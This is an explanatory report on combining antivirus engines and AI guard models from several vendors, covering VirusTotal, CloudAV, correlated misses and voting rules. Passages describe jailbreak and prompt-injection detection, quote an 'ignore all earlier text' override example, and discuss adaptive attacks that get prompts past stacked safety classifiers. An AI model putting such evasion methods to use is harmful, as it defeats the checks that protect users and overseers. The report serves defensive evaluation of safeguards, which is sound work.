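# Multi-engine antivirus scanning as a precedent for combining AI guard models from several vendors

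## How antivirus engines and AI guard models are combined

Multi-engine scanning runs one file or web address through many vendors' malware detectors and reports every verdict. VirusTotal, the best-known service of this kind, has offered it since 2004, and researchers have used its records to measure how often antivirus products miss the same malicious file, disagree about it or copy each other. Companies that deploy AI systems can likewise buy guard models from many vendors. These models classify an AI system's prompts or outputs as allowed or not allowed. Some companies run guards from two or more vendors on the same traffic, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The antivirus industry has about twenty years of experience with this approach.

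### How an engine reaches a verdict

An engine is one vendor's antivirus detector, whether it runs alone or inside a scanning service. The oldest part of most engines is a database of signatures. A signature identifies known malware by a characteristic sequence of bytes or by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Signatures are highly accurate for known threats, according to IEEE's *Anti-virus Software*, but give no protection against malware that nobody has catalogued yet.

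Hashes are especially easy to evade, because changing one character of a file completely changes its hash. In *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques*, Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues (2025) collected VirusTotal's reports on more than four million Windows program files from 2022 and 2023. Exact hashes linked only 16% to 18.5% of the files to similar ones, but about 80% had the same list of imported functions as another file in the collection. Many files with new hashes are therefore probably small variations on older files.

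Vendors added heuristics to deal with such variations. Rutgers' *Introduction to Malware and Taxonomy* describes a heuristic as a rule that searches a file for suspicious characteristics without an exact match. Machine learning now does part of this work. Microsoft, for example, runs small models on the user's computer that return a verdict within milliseconds, with separate models for program files, Office macros and other file types that attackers favour.

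All of these methods can examine a file before it runs. With behaviour monitoring, the engine watches the running program for actions such as altering the boot sector, listing every file on the disk or contacting a server that an attacker controls. Many engines also use cloud lookup, sending a file's hash to the vendor's central service and receiving the file's reputation in return. This lets a vendor extend a new verdict to all its customers without first sending out an update. For *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues had access to one vendor's record of cloud lookup queries from tens of millions of Windows devices.

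Vendors mix these methods in different proportions. OPSWAT, which runs its own multi-engine service, labels each engine by method in its *List of Anti-Malware Engines*. It lists Bitdefender and the open-source ClamAV as signature based, CrowdStrike Falcon ML as AI based, and Avira as both. The difference in methods is some reason to expect engines to miss different malware, though they may still depend on the same malware samples.

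### One file's path through VirusTotal

The Spanish security company Hispasec launched VirusTotal in June 2004 with a handful of scanners, according to security analyst Randy Abrams in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2017). Google bought VirusTotal in 2012 and moved it into Chronicle, a unit of Google Cloud, in 2018, according to The Hacker News' *VirusTotal Data Leak Exposes Some Registered Customers' Details* (2023).

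VirusTotal's *How it works* gives the number of antivirus scanners and web blocklisting services as "over 70". Scores on recent files give more exact counts. For example, VirusTotal's October 2026 blog post *Process trees in Livehunt* includes scores of 45/76 and 0/77, where the second number is the number of engines that reviewed the file.

A user can submit a file to VirusTotal through its website, a browser extension or their own program. According to Abuadbba and colleagues, VirusTotal first computes the file's hash and searches its database for an existing report. If it finds none, it forwards the file to the engines. The analysis status then changes from "queued" to "in progress" to "completed", and the table of verdicts meanwhile fills in.

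Each row of the table holds one engine's name, its version, the date of its last signature update and its result. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, the technical documentation for these records, includes a sample in which ALYac classified a file as malicious and labelled it "Dialer.Webdialer.F", while Avast-Mobile returned "undetected". "Undetected" means only that the engine reported nothing, and "harmless" is a separate category. A row can also record that the engine timed out, failed or could not handle the type of file. The number of engines that flagged the file as harmful appears above the table, and is 44 out of 60 in the sample that accompanies VirusTotal's *Reports*. VirusTotal describes itself as an aggregator, so users must decide for themselves how to act on a count of 44 or of 3.

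Files that few or no engines flag are the hard cases. In the October 2026 post, only 14 of 76 engines had flagged a script named to look like a request for a price quotation. When VirusTotal's partners ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, it started a hidden chain of programs that copied Chrome's stored logins. Another file was flagged by none of 77 engines, correctly, because it was an unmodified Microsoft program. However, malware had dropped it on the machine under a random name and used it to launch the next stage of an attack.

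A verdict on VirusTotal can also differ from that of the same vendor's product on a customer's computer. VirusTotal runs command-line versions of the engines and notes that vendors often tune them specially, with stronger heuristics or beta signatures. Its *Contributors* list includes the configuration in some eng​ines' names, such as "Avira (no cloud)" and "SentinelOne (Static ML)". Abrams adds that some vendors deliberately hide a detection from public scanners because malware authors use them to check their work. A miss on VirusTotal is thus a miss by one configuration of an engine, and the vendor's full product might still have stopped the file once it ran. This caveat applies to every study that uses VirusTotal data.

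### What the vendors get back

VirusTotal began as an exchange in which users received a report from several scanners, and antivirus companies received new malware samples. It still sends the results of each scan to the submitter and to the participating vendors, who use them to improve their products. Paying customers and antivirus partners can also obtain the files. Van Liebergen and colleagues counted an average of about one million new files a day in late 2021.

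VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) requires a scanning company to add its own engine to the public service before it can receive the other engines' results. VirusTotal (2025) reaffirmed this rule when it introduced new price tiers, which exclude security vendors that contribute no detections. Contributors get a free "feed of blindspots", presumably files that other engines flag and theirs does not. In *VirusTotal's Mission Continues*, VirusTotal's founder, Bernardo Quintero (2024), says that Google's own threat intelligence business gets the same access to the crowdsourced data as every other partner.

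This sharing helps every vendor catch more malware, but it makes counts of verdicts harder to interpret. If one vendor flags a file because another did, the two flags represent only one finding. In its 2016 policy, VirusTotal tells vendors not to copy each other's signatures without scrutiny of their own. A year earlier, VirusTotal (2015) had started tagging files it knew to be clean before sending them to vendors, so that one engine's mistaken flag would not set off a "snowball effect". Some vendors also license another vendor's engine and sell it under their own name, which creates the same problem.

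### Guard models and gateways

A guard model does for text roughly what an engine does for files. Most current guards are language models trained further on labelled examples so that they output a classification instead of a conversation. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a typical one, an 8-billion-parameter model that the software company ServiceNow trained on about 328,000 examples, all generated with other language models. At run time, the guard receives the text with an instruction and returns two judgements.

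The first judgement is whether the content is unsafe, and if so in which category, such as toxicity or misinformation. The second is whether the text is adversarial, meaning that someone wrote it to get around the AI system's restrictions (a jailbreak) or to insert their own instructions (a prompt injection). Text can be unsafe without being adversarial, such as a plain request for bomb-making instructions. The reverse is also possible, as with a command to ignore all earlier text and say hello.

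Several large developers publish guard models that anyone can download, including Meta (Llama Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian), Google (ShieldGemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard). They do not all do the same job. ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Llama Guard has no dedicated mechanism for jailbreaks, so Meta offers a much smaller model, Llama Prompt Guard, for them. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and lets the customer decide whether "controversial" counts as a flag. OpenAI supplies no default policy with gpt-oss-safeguard, so each customer has to write the rules the model applies.

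Other guards are hosted services that receive a company's text and return a verdict. Examples are OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google Cloud Model Armor and Lakera Guard. A company can switch on all five through one gateway, software that relays requests between its applications and the AI models they use. The guard directory of one gateway, LiteLLM, had more than 50 entries in December 2026. Most were products of outside vendors, including the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Mergers have already put some of the listed names under one owner.

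A customer adds Lakera Guard, for instance, by entering it in the gateway's configuration file and choosing whether it screens each request before, during or after the call to the AI model. Many of the guards can either block a request or only log it. Some, such as the one from Palo Alto Networks, also have a "fail-open" setting, which lets requests through when the guard does not respond, just as if it had found them clean.

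VirusTotal only reports what its engines found, whereas a gateway sits in the path of live traffic and must act on the guards' verdicts immediately. The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters more to a buyer of guards than to most people who look up a file on VirusTotal.

### Misses, false alarms and rules for combining verdicts

A miss is a harmful item that a detector lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. Both terms assume that someone knows which items are harmful, which is not always clear. Abrams gives the example of a prank program that displayed a message box and loudly played an embarrassing sentence through the speakers. Twenty of 36 engines on VirusTotal did not flag it, and the labels from the others ranged from "joke" to "trojan". Abrams considers both flagging and not flagging it valid. The same ambiguity affects guard models when two vendors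 define a category such as harassment differently. Their verdicts may then differ because their policies differ, without either model being wrong.

A stack is a set of detectors that receive the same input, together with a rule for combining their verdicts. The simplest rule is the any-flag rule, which blocks an item if at least one detector flags it. A customer who switches on two guards in blocking mode is using this rule. Under the threshold rule, an item counts as malicious only if at least *t* detectors flag it. Malware researchers commonly use this rule to label the files in a collection as malicious or benign. Abuadbba and colleagues found that most papers set *t* between 2 and 4, a few accept a single flag, and thresholds as high as 40 are rare.

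An invented example with three detectors and five items shows how the rules behave.

| Item | Truth | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Any-flag rule | Threshold rule, *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | Flag | Flag | – | Blocks | Blocks |
| 2 | Harmful | – | – | Flag | Blocks | Miss |
| 3 | Harmful | – | – | – | Miss | Miss |
| 4 | Harmless | – | – | Flag | False alarm | Passes |
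| 5 | Harmless | – | – | – | Passes | Passes |

With all three detectors, the any-flag rule catches two of the three harmful items and raises one false alarm. Requiring two flags removes the false alarm but misses item 2. Item 3 is a joint miss, a harmful item that every detector lets through, so no rule that only counts flags can catch it without also blocking item 5.

Each detector in the table catches one harmful item, so their catch rates are equal. But a buyer who already has A gains nothing by adding B, which catches the same item, while adding C would double the catches and add a false alarm. A second vendor can help only on items that the first one misses, so whether it is worth paying for depends on whether the two miss the same items. In probability terms, this is the correlation between their errors.

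## What probability theory says a second detector adds

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two detectors examine the same harmful items, and the first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one gives no information about whether the other misses, the pair will miss p₁ × p₂ of the items. Two detectors that each miss 10% would then jointly miss 1%. This multiplication, which buyers often have in mind when they add a second detector, is wrong if the misses are correlated.

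For the general case, give each detector a variable that equals 1 when it misses an item and 0 when it catches it. The product of the two variables is 1 only on a joint miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the averages are p₁ and p₂. The covariance is the correlation coefficient times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Statisticians call the correlation coefficient of two such yes-or-no variables phi. The joint miss rate is therefore

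p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

This formula is exact for any two detectors that see the same items. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives it in covariance form for two computer programs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives it in terms of the correlation coefficient for AI safeguards.

For two detectors that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so the pair misses 1% + (9% × phi). That is 1% if phi is 0, 5.5% if phi is 0.5, and 10% if phi is 1. With a phi of 0.5, the second detector catches 45% of what the first one missed, compared with 90% under independence. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second detector, but the second still helps as long as it catches anything the first misses.

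Phi is hard to compare between pairs of detectors with different miss rates, because it can reach 1 only if both detectors in a pair miss equally often. If one detector misses 10% and the other 2%, phi cannot exceed 0.43, and at that value the weaker detector catches nothing that the better one misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% and have the same phi of 0.43 would jointly miss only 4.9%, about half of what either misses alone. A buyer therefore needs both miss rates along with phi, or just the joint miss rate.

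### Why separately built detectors fail together

This theory comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions run side by side and vote on the output. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) traces the method to the late 1970s. Supporters of the method expected that teams with no contact would make different mistakes, so the versions would rarely fail together.

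Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing programs separately does not make their failures independent. Their argument uses the difficulty of an input, the probability that a program picked at random from all those programmers might write would fail on it. For detectors, difficulty is the probability that a randomly picked detector misses a given harmful item.

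Take an item with difficulty θ. Two separately built detectors miss it independently of each other, so they both miss it with probability θ². The joint miss rate over a whole collection is the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the rate under independence. The second is zero if all items are equally hard and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

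Suppose that detectors miss 5% of the items in an easy group and 55% of those in a hard group, and that the easy group makes up 90% of the collection. Each detector then misses 10% overall. Both detectors in a pair miss 0.25% of the easy items and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 3.25% of the whole collection. This is more than three times the 1% expected under independence and corresponds to a phi of 0.25. The misses are correlated even though no vendor copied another or shared data with it, because an item that the first detector misses has a 55% chance of being in the hard group, compared with 10% for an item chosen at random.

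Each added detector of the same kind helps less than the one before, because the items still missed are mostly hard ones. In this example, three detectors together miss 1.7% and five miss 0.5%. If their misses were independent, those figures would be 0.1% and 0.001%.

The problem remains even when the components are very reliable. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to get below that rate. Eckhardt and Lee chose this distribution of difficulty for illustration, since nobody had measured one.

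The result is an average over randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Software engineers also seldom have enough versions of one program to estimate how hard each input is. Antivirus researchers can do this more easily because dozens of engines examine the same file. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) calculates each malware sample's difficulty as the share of scans that failed to detect it.

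### Detectors that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee treated all programs as draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to programs written with different methods, where the difficulty of an input depends on the method. For instance, a new variant of old malware may be hard for an engine that relies on signatures but easy for one that watches how programs behave. For two methods, the joint miss rate is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their difficulties, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

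The earlier example changes if the two detectors have separate hard groups. Suppose each detector misses 55% of its own hard tenth of the collection and 5% of everything else. Each still misses 10% overall, but the pair misses only 0.75%, slightly less than under independence, and phi is about −0.03.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Littlewood and Miller analysed data from two experiments. One showed a positive correlation and the other a negative one, but the negative case was rather contrived and involved deliberately planted errors. A negative phi would also add little beyond independence. If each detector misses 10%, independence would leave a joint miss rate of 1%, so a negative phi can lower that rate by at most one percentage point. In practice, using a different method is useful mainly because it may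 bring a clearly positive phi closer to zero.

The second detector must also be good enough by itself. In the example with a shared hard group, two detectors that each miss 10% jointly miss 3.25%. Replacing one of them with an independent detector that misses 40% would raise the joint miss rate to 4%.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the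 experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

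Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of these and 613 others, so the Irvine program could not have corrected any of the Virginia program's errors. Phi for this pair is still only about 0.59, because the two failure rates differ.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson judged that the specification had not caused the faults, and suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

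Redundancy still helped considerably. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a group of three using a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 1. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment was small, its programming process casual and its testing inadequate. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. They concluded that independence can hold if teams follow a rigorous process.

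In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson mainly argued that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, while redundancy depends on whether programs fail on the same input. In their own data, faults that looked unrelated had often caused failures on the same inputs. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence statistically.

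According to Knight and Leveson, a later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. It used 20 programs from four universities, written with a method close to that of the UCLA group, and one of their critics took part. The evidence against independence is strong, at least for small programs written by students. It is less clear how much redundancy would improve reliability in a large industrial project, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

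Instead of assuming independence, a buyer can measure how often both detectors miss the same item, but this takes a large sample if joint misses are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.1% requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. For the same assurance about joint misses, the buyer would need to test about 4,600 representative harmful items, and at least one detector would have to catch each of them. Life-critical software must be far more reliable, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for such software.

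### False alarms and voting rules

A second detector also brings its own false alarms. Under the any-flag rule, a harmless item passes only if every detector passes it. If three detectors each flag 2% of harmless items independently, 0.98³ or 94.1% of harmless items pass, and the other 5.9% are flagged. The combined rate can range from 2%, if all three flag the same items, to 6%, if their false alarms never overlap, so independence is close to the worst case.

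Under the any-flag rule, a buyer gets fewer false alarms if the detectors' false alarms are correlated, but more misses if their misses are correlated. The first correlation is measured on harmless items and the second on harmful ones, so neither can be estimated from data on the other. Bishop and colleagues, for example, had only confirmed malware and so could not measure false alarms.

False alarms matter a great deal when harmful items are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests to an AI system are harmful, and a company with one detector adds a second. If both behave as in the example with the shared hard group, the second catches about 7 more harmful requests. If each has an independent false alarm rate of 2%, the second also blocks about 1,960 more harmless requests, or roughly 290 for each additional catch. The company could instead have made its first detector more sensitive, so a fair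 comparison is between the pair and a single detector adjusted to the pair's combined false alarm rate.

The table below compares the any-flag rule with a two-flag threshold for three detectors that each miss 10% of harmful items and flag 2% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses with a shared hard group | False alarms if independent | Possible range of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
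| One detector alone | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Any of three flags | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 2% to 6% |
| Two of three flag | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.12% | 0% to 3% |

If the detectors make errors independently, requiring two flags cuts both misses and false alarms well below those of a single detector. If they share a group of hard items, half of the reduction in misses disappears. On those hard items, the rule misses 57%, compared with 55% for one detector, because a majority vote increases errors when each voter is wrong more than half the time.

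In the worst case, the two-of-three rule misses 15% of harmful items even though each detector misses only 10%. This happens when every item that any detector misses is missed by exactly two of the three. Using detectors with different methods can therefore make a two-of-three vote worse, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix for such a vote. Under the any-flag rule, an extra detector can never increase the misses if all detectors see the same unaltered item.

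Some AI safeguards alter the prompt, for instance by adding instructions to it, before the next layer receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a stack that included such layers. From each layer's separate results, they estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of the harmless prompts in their test, but it refused 83%.

### An adversary who chooses the inputs

Phi and the joint miss rate are averages over a particular collection of items. They apply to future traffic only if it resembles that collection, and an attacker has good reason to make that traffic different. In the example with the shared hard group, the pair misses 3.25% of the whole collection, but an attacker who sends only hard items gets 30.25% of them through. Phi among those hard items is exactly 0, so two detectors can be uncorrelated and still give little protection once an attacker has found items that are hard for both.

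An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing both detectors, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Malware authors can test their files on public scanners and discard the ones that are detected before attacking anyone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish between three easily confused measurements of AI safeguards. The first is whether the same harmful request gets past each safeguard when the attacker words it differently for each. The second is whether a single prompt gets past both, which is what the joint-miss formula describes. The third is whether an attacker working against the complete stack can get through, which is the situation a company faces. Two safeguards may each miss a specially worded version of the same request, although each would have caught the version that got past the other. A high correlation between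 separate attacks therefore does not show that the stack is weak. The stack may still fail against an attacker who knows about both safeguards, even if phi is low on a fixed set of prompts.

Leong (2026) measured attacks of both kinds in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. When the attack took only one classifier into account, a second one flagged 37 of the 49 inputs that got past the first. An attack that took both classifiers into account, tested on a different and more closely related pair, got 11 of 20 prompts past both. Because the pairs differ, the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole gap, but the 37 catches don't show how well a second detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

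## Combining engines on captured malware

Once several engines have scanned the same malware, researchers can count joint misses instead of estimating them from each engine's miss rate. Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) at the University of Michigan did this in *CloudAV* with ten engines that they ran themselves. Researchers at City University London and their partners later used VirusTotal's verdicts from more than 30 engines. Both groups then calculated what different combinations of engines would have caught.

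### CloudAV

CloudAV moved antivirus scanning from individual computers to a central server. A small program on each computer stopped every executable file before it could run and computed the file's hash. If the server had no earlier verdict for that hash, it passed the file to ten antivirus engines and to two behavioural engines that ran it in isolation and recorded its actions. An administrator could set how many engines had to flag a file before the system treated it as unsafe. The server also kept the files, so it could rescan them after a signature update and find computers that had already run newly recognised malware.

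The Michigan group ran CloudAV in campus computer labs for more than six months. Users in one lab started about 20,500 programs a day, but only about 217 were distinct files, so CloudAV answered 99.8% of requests from stored verdicts. An engine took 1.3 seconds on average to scan a new file. In one case, several engines flagged a supposed computer-game key generator that the McAfee product on the same machine had let through.

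Oberheide and colleagues measured detection on 7,220 malware samples that the security company Arbor Networks had collected between November 2006 and November 2007. The samples came from honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks), spam traps and automated web browsing. The group updated the engines once, the day after collection ended, so vendors had had up to a year to add signatures for the oldest samples but only days for the newest.

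The table shows the share of malware detected under the any-flag rule, averaged over all sets of each size.

| Age of samples | One engine | Two | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 59.6% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Up to a month | 63.1% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Up to three months | 73.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

The average single engine detected 83% of the whole year's samples, and all ten together detected 98%. For samples from the last day, the figures were 52% and 88%, but an average day yielded only 20 samples. An earlier prototype with eight antivirus and two behavioural engines detected over 98% of 5,066 malicious files, compared with 54% to 86% for single products (Oberheide, 2007, *USENIX Security, HotSec, WOOT 2007*).

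Each added engine helped less than the one before. On the last week's samples, the second engine raised the detection rate by 18 percentage points, the third by 7 and the tenth by only 0.4. Based on the engines' individual miss rates, an average pair would have missed about 16% of these samples if misses were independent, but the actual figure was 22.4%. Under the same assumption, all ten engines together would have missed about 0.006%, but they missed 5.6%.

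The choice of engines mattered as much as their number. Kaspersky alone detected 78.6% of the last week's samples, slightly more than the average pair of engines. The best set of three reached 93.6%, while the worst reached 69.1%. A weak engine could still help another weak engine. The open-source ClamAV detected 47% by itself, but adding it raised Avast's coverage by 24.6%, compared with 2.3% for Kaspersky.

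Oberheide and colleagues also tested threshold rules on 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password recovery tools.

| | One flag required | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected over the full year | 97.7% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| False alarms among the 12 files | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Requiring four engines to flag a file removed all 12 false alarms and still caught far more malware than an average single engine. However, the group chose these files because an engine had flagged them, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate, which would require a representative collection of harmless files. A threshold also doesn't remove every false alarm. During the campus trial, several engines flagged PsExec, a legitimate tool for controlling computers remotely, which a network administrator was using.

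### The City University samples

In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues examined 1,599 samples from a network of honeypots. The honeypots had received them in successful attacks between February and August 2008, and all were working Windows programs, so there was little doubt that they were malicious. Every day for up to 30 days, the team sent each sample to VirusTotal, where 32 engines scanned it with their latest signatures.

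No engine detected every sample in every scan, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs (18%) did so under the any-flag rule. Only 163 pairs (33%) did better than the best single engine, so a pair picked at random would usually have been no improvement on it. In some pairs, the weaker engine added nothing because it had missed every file that the better one missed.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues extended the analysis to larger sets in *Diversity for Security* (2011). They first dropped the six worst engines, which had each missed more than 10% of their scans. They argued that no administrator would buy such engines and that including them would exaggerate the benefit of combining engines. Dropping them still raised the share of perfect pairs from 18% to 25%. Among the remaining 26 engines, 52% of sets of three were perfect, as were 87% of sets of five and 99% of sets of eight. Every set of 15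 was perfect, because no sample escaped more than 14 engines on any one day.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because single engines already did very well on this collection. The best engine missed only one sample, in about 13 of up to 47,970 scans, so pairing it with any engine that always detected that sample would have given perfect detection.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than the number of scans suggests, because most scans were repeats of the same files. Even if all 1,599 samples were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.29% at 99% confidence with no misses observed. But the samples were not fully independent. The honeypots had received 1,054 of them only once, and Gashi and colleagues sorted these into 81 families of similar files, which were probably copies of malware that rewrites itself each time it spreads.

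The average miss rate is more useful to a buyer. In a 2012 report on the same data, Bishop and colleagues found that the average pair of engines missed about a tenth as much malware as the average single engine. Sets of three that required two engines to flag a file missed about a fifth as much. These ratios stayed fairly constant as the researchers removed up to 11 of the weaker engines.

Requiring more flags made perfect detection much rarer. Only 4.6% of sets of three were perfect when two engines had to agree, compared with 52% under the any-flag rule. With majority voting, the share of perfect sets never exceeded 5.5%, even in larger sets. The hardest samples kept it low. If only 12 of the 26 engines flag a file, no set of 25 can produce the 13 flags needed for a majority. Adding engines did help when the number of required flags stayed fixed. Making about 90% of sets perfect took about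 five engines per set under the any-flag rule, eight when two had to agree and more than ten when three had to agree.

### Why imperfect sets became so rare

Bishop and colleagues called a set faulty if it missed at least one sample in at least one scan. They noticed that the share of faulty sets fell faster and faster as they added engines, and in 2011 they fitted this curve for sets of N engines:

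P(faulty | N) = (p^N)^(N/2), which equals p^(N²/2).

Bishop and colleagues introduced p as the probability that a single engine misses at least one sample. All 26 engines missed at least one, so that probability was actually 1, and the p in the curve is only a number chosen to fit the data. A value of about 0.865 fits well. They suggested that, if the curve also held for other collections, researchers could test pairs or sets of three and predict how larger sets would perform. By 2012 they had still not managed to derive the curve from theory.

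A simpler explanation, which does not come from the published studies, is that the engines were drawn from a limited pool. Suppose that m of the 26 engines miss a particular sample. The share of N-engine sets that miss it jointly is

C(m, N) / C(26, N),

where C(m, N) is the number of ways to choose N engines from m. Adding one more engine multiplies this share by (m − N)/(26 − N). An ordinary exponential curve would multiply it by the same factor at every step, but here the factor shrinks, because each faulty set has already used up some of the engines that miss the sample. With m = 14, going from one engine to two leaves 52% of the share, going from nine to ten leaves 29%, and going from 14 to 15 leaves nothing.

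The table compares the observed shares with the fitted curve and with the effect of one sample that 14 engines miss.

| Engines, N | Faulty sets observed | Fitted curve, p = 0.865 | Sets that miss the one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | 14% |
| 5 | 13% | 16% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 0.97% | 0.97% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 14 | 0.00005% | 0.00007% | 0.00001% |
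| 15 | 0 | 0.000008% | 0 |

One such sample produces the accelerating fall but too few faulty sets. The published counts show that most of the others were subsets of five faulty sets of 14 engines. These were the only faulty sets of that size, and since no sample was missed by 15 engines, each must be the complete list of engines that missed some sample on some day. If overlaps are ignored, the five lists contain 70 sets of 13 engines and 5,005 sets of ten, close to the 71 and 5,148 that Bishop and colleagues counted.

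A few joint misses therefore account for nearly all the faulty large sets. These misses may involve fewer than five samples, since engines can miss the same file on different days. Small sets also fail on many moderately hard samples, which is why the observed share for pairs is much higher than 28%. Results for pairs therefore provide little information about the few files that large sets miss, so the curve is a poor basis for the predictions Bishop and colleagues had in mind.

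The curve also doesn't measure how much malware gets through. A set of engines counts as faulty whether it misses one file on one day or a hundred files every day. A larger collection would probably make more sets faulty even if the engines were equally good, because it would contain more files that are hard to detect.

### Results on later malware

In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), Cukier, Gashi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 922 samples from August 2012. Their honeypots used 1,136 internet addresses in France, Germany, Morocco and the United States. They dropped seven of 42 VirusTotal engines that missed more than 10% of scans, leaving 35.

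| | 2008 samples | 2012 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Engines analysed | 26 | 35 |
| Perfect pairs | 25% | Under 12% |
| Perfect sets of three | 52% | Under 24% |
| Engines needed for over half of sets to be perfect | 3 | 6 |
| Engines needed for every set to be perfect | 15 | 32 |

The gains look much smaller, although many single engines did extremely well. The three best each failed only one scan in the whole study, or about one in 20,000. The difference comes largely from the hardest file, which 31 of the 35 engines missed.

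By the same counting argument, one such file alone makes 78% of pairs and 69% of sets of three faulty. It makes 52% of sets of five faulty but only 45% of sets of six, which matches the finding that more than half of sets were perfect from six engines upward. Cukier and colleagues needed 14 to 15 engines for 90% of sets to be perfect, and this file alone would leave 11.4% of sets faulty at 14 engines and 9.3% at 15. The lower shares of perfect sets are therefore weak evidence that combining engines had become less useful in general.

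Cukier and colleagues also reported that majority voting had improved. More than 34% of sets of 27 or 29 engines were perfect under a majority vote, compared with less than 6% in the earlier data. This is hard to reconcile with a file that 31 engines missed, since at most four others could have flagged it, too few for a majority in sets that large. The discrepancy may arise because VirusTotal did not always return a verdict from every engine. Until it is explained, the result is not a sound reason to prefer majority voting.

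### At-risk time and regressions

An engine that misses a new sample may detect it a few days later, after its vendor has added a signature. The at-risk time is the number of days between the sample's appearance and its first detection. Under the any-flag rule, a set of engines is at risk only until its fastest engine detects the sample. If one engine takes ten days and another takes three, the pair's at-risk time is three days.

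Oberheide and colleagues measured this delay for McAfee by running a year's archive of its weekly signature files on their samples. For the 5,147 samples that an update eventually covered, the average delay was 48 days and the median was 40. The abstract of *CloudAV* gives 48 days as the average for "an antivirus engine", but the figure is for McAfee alone.

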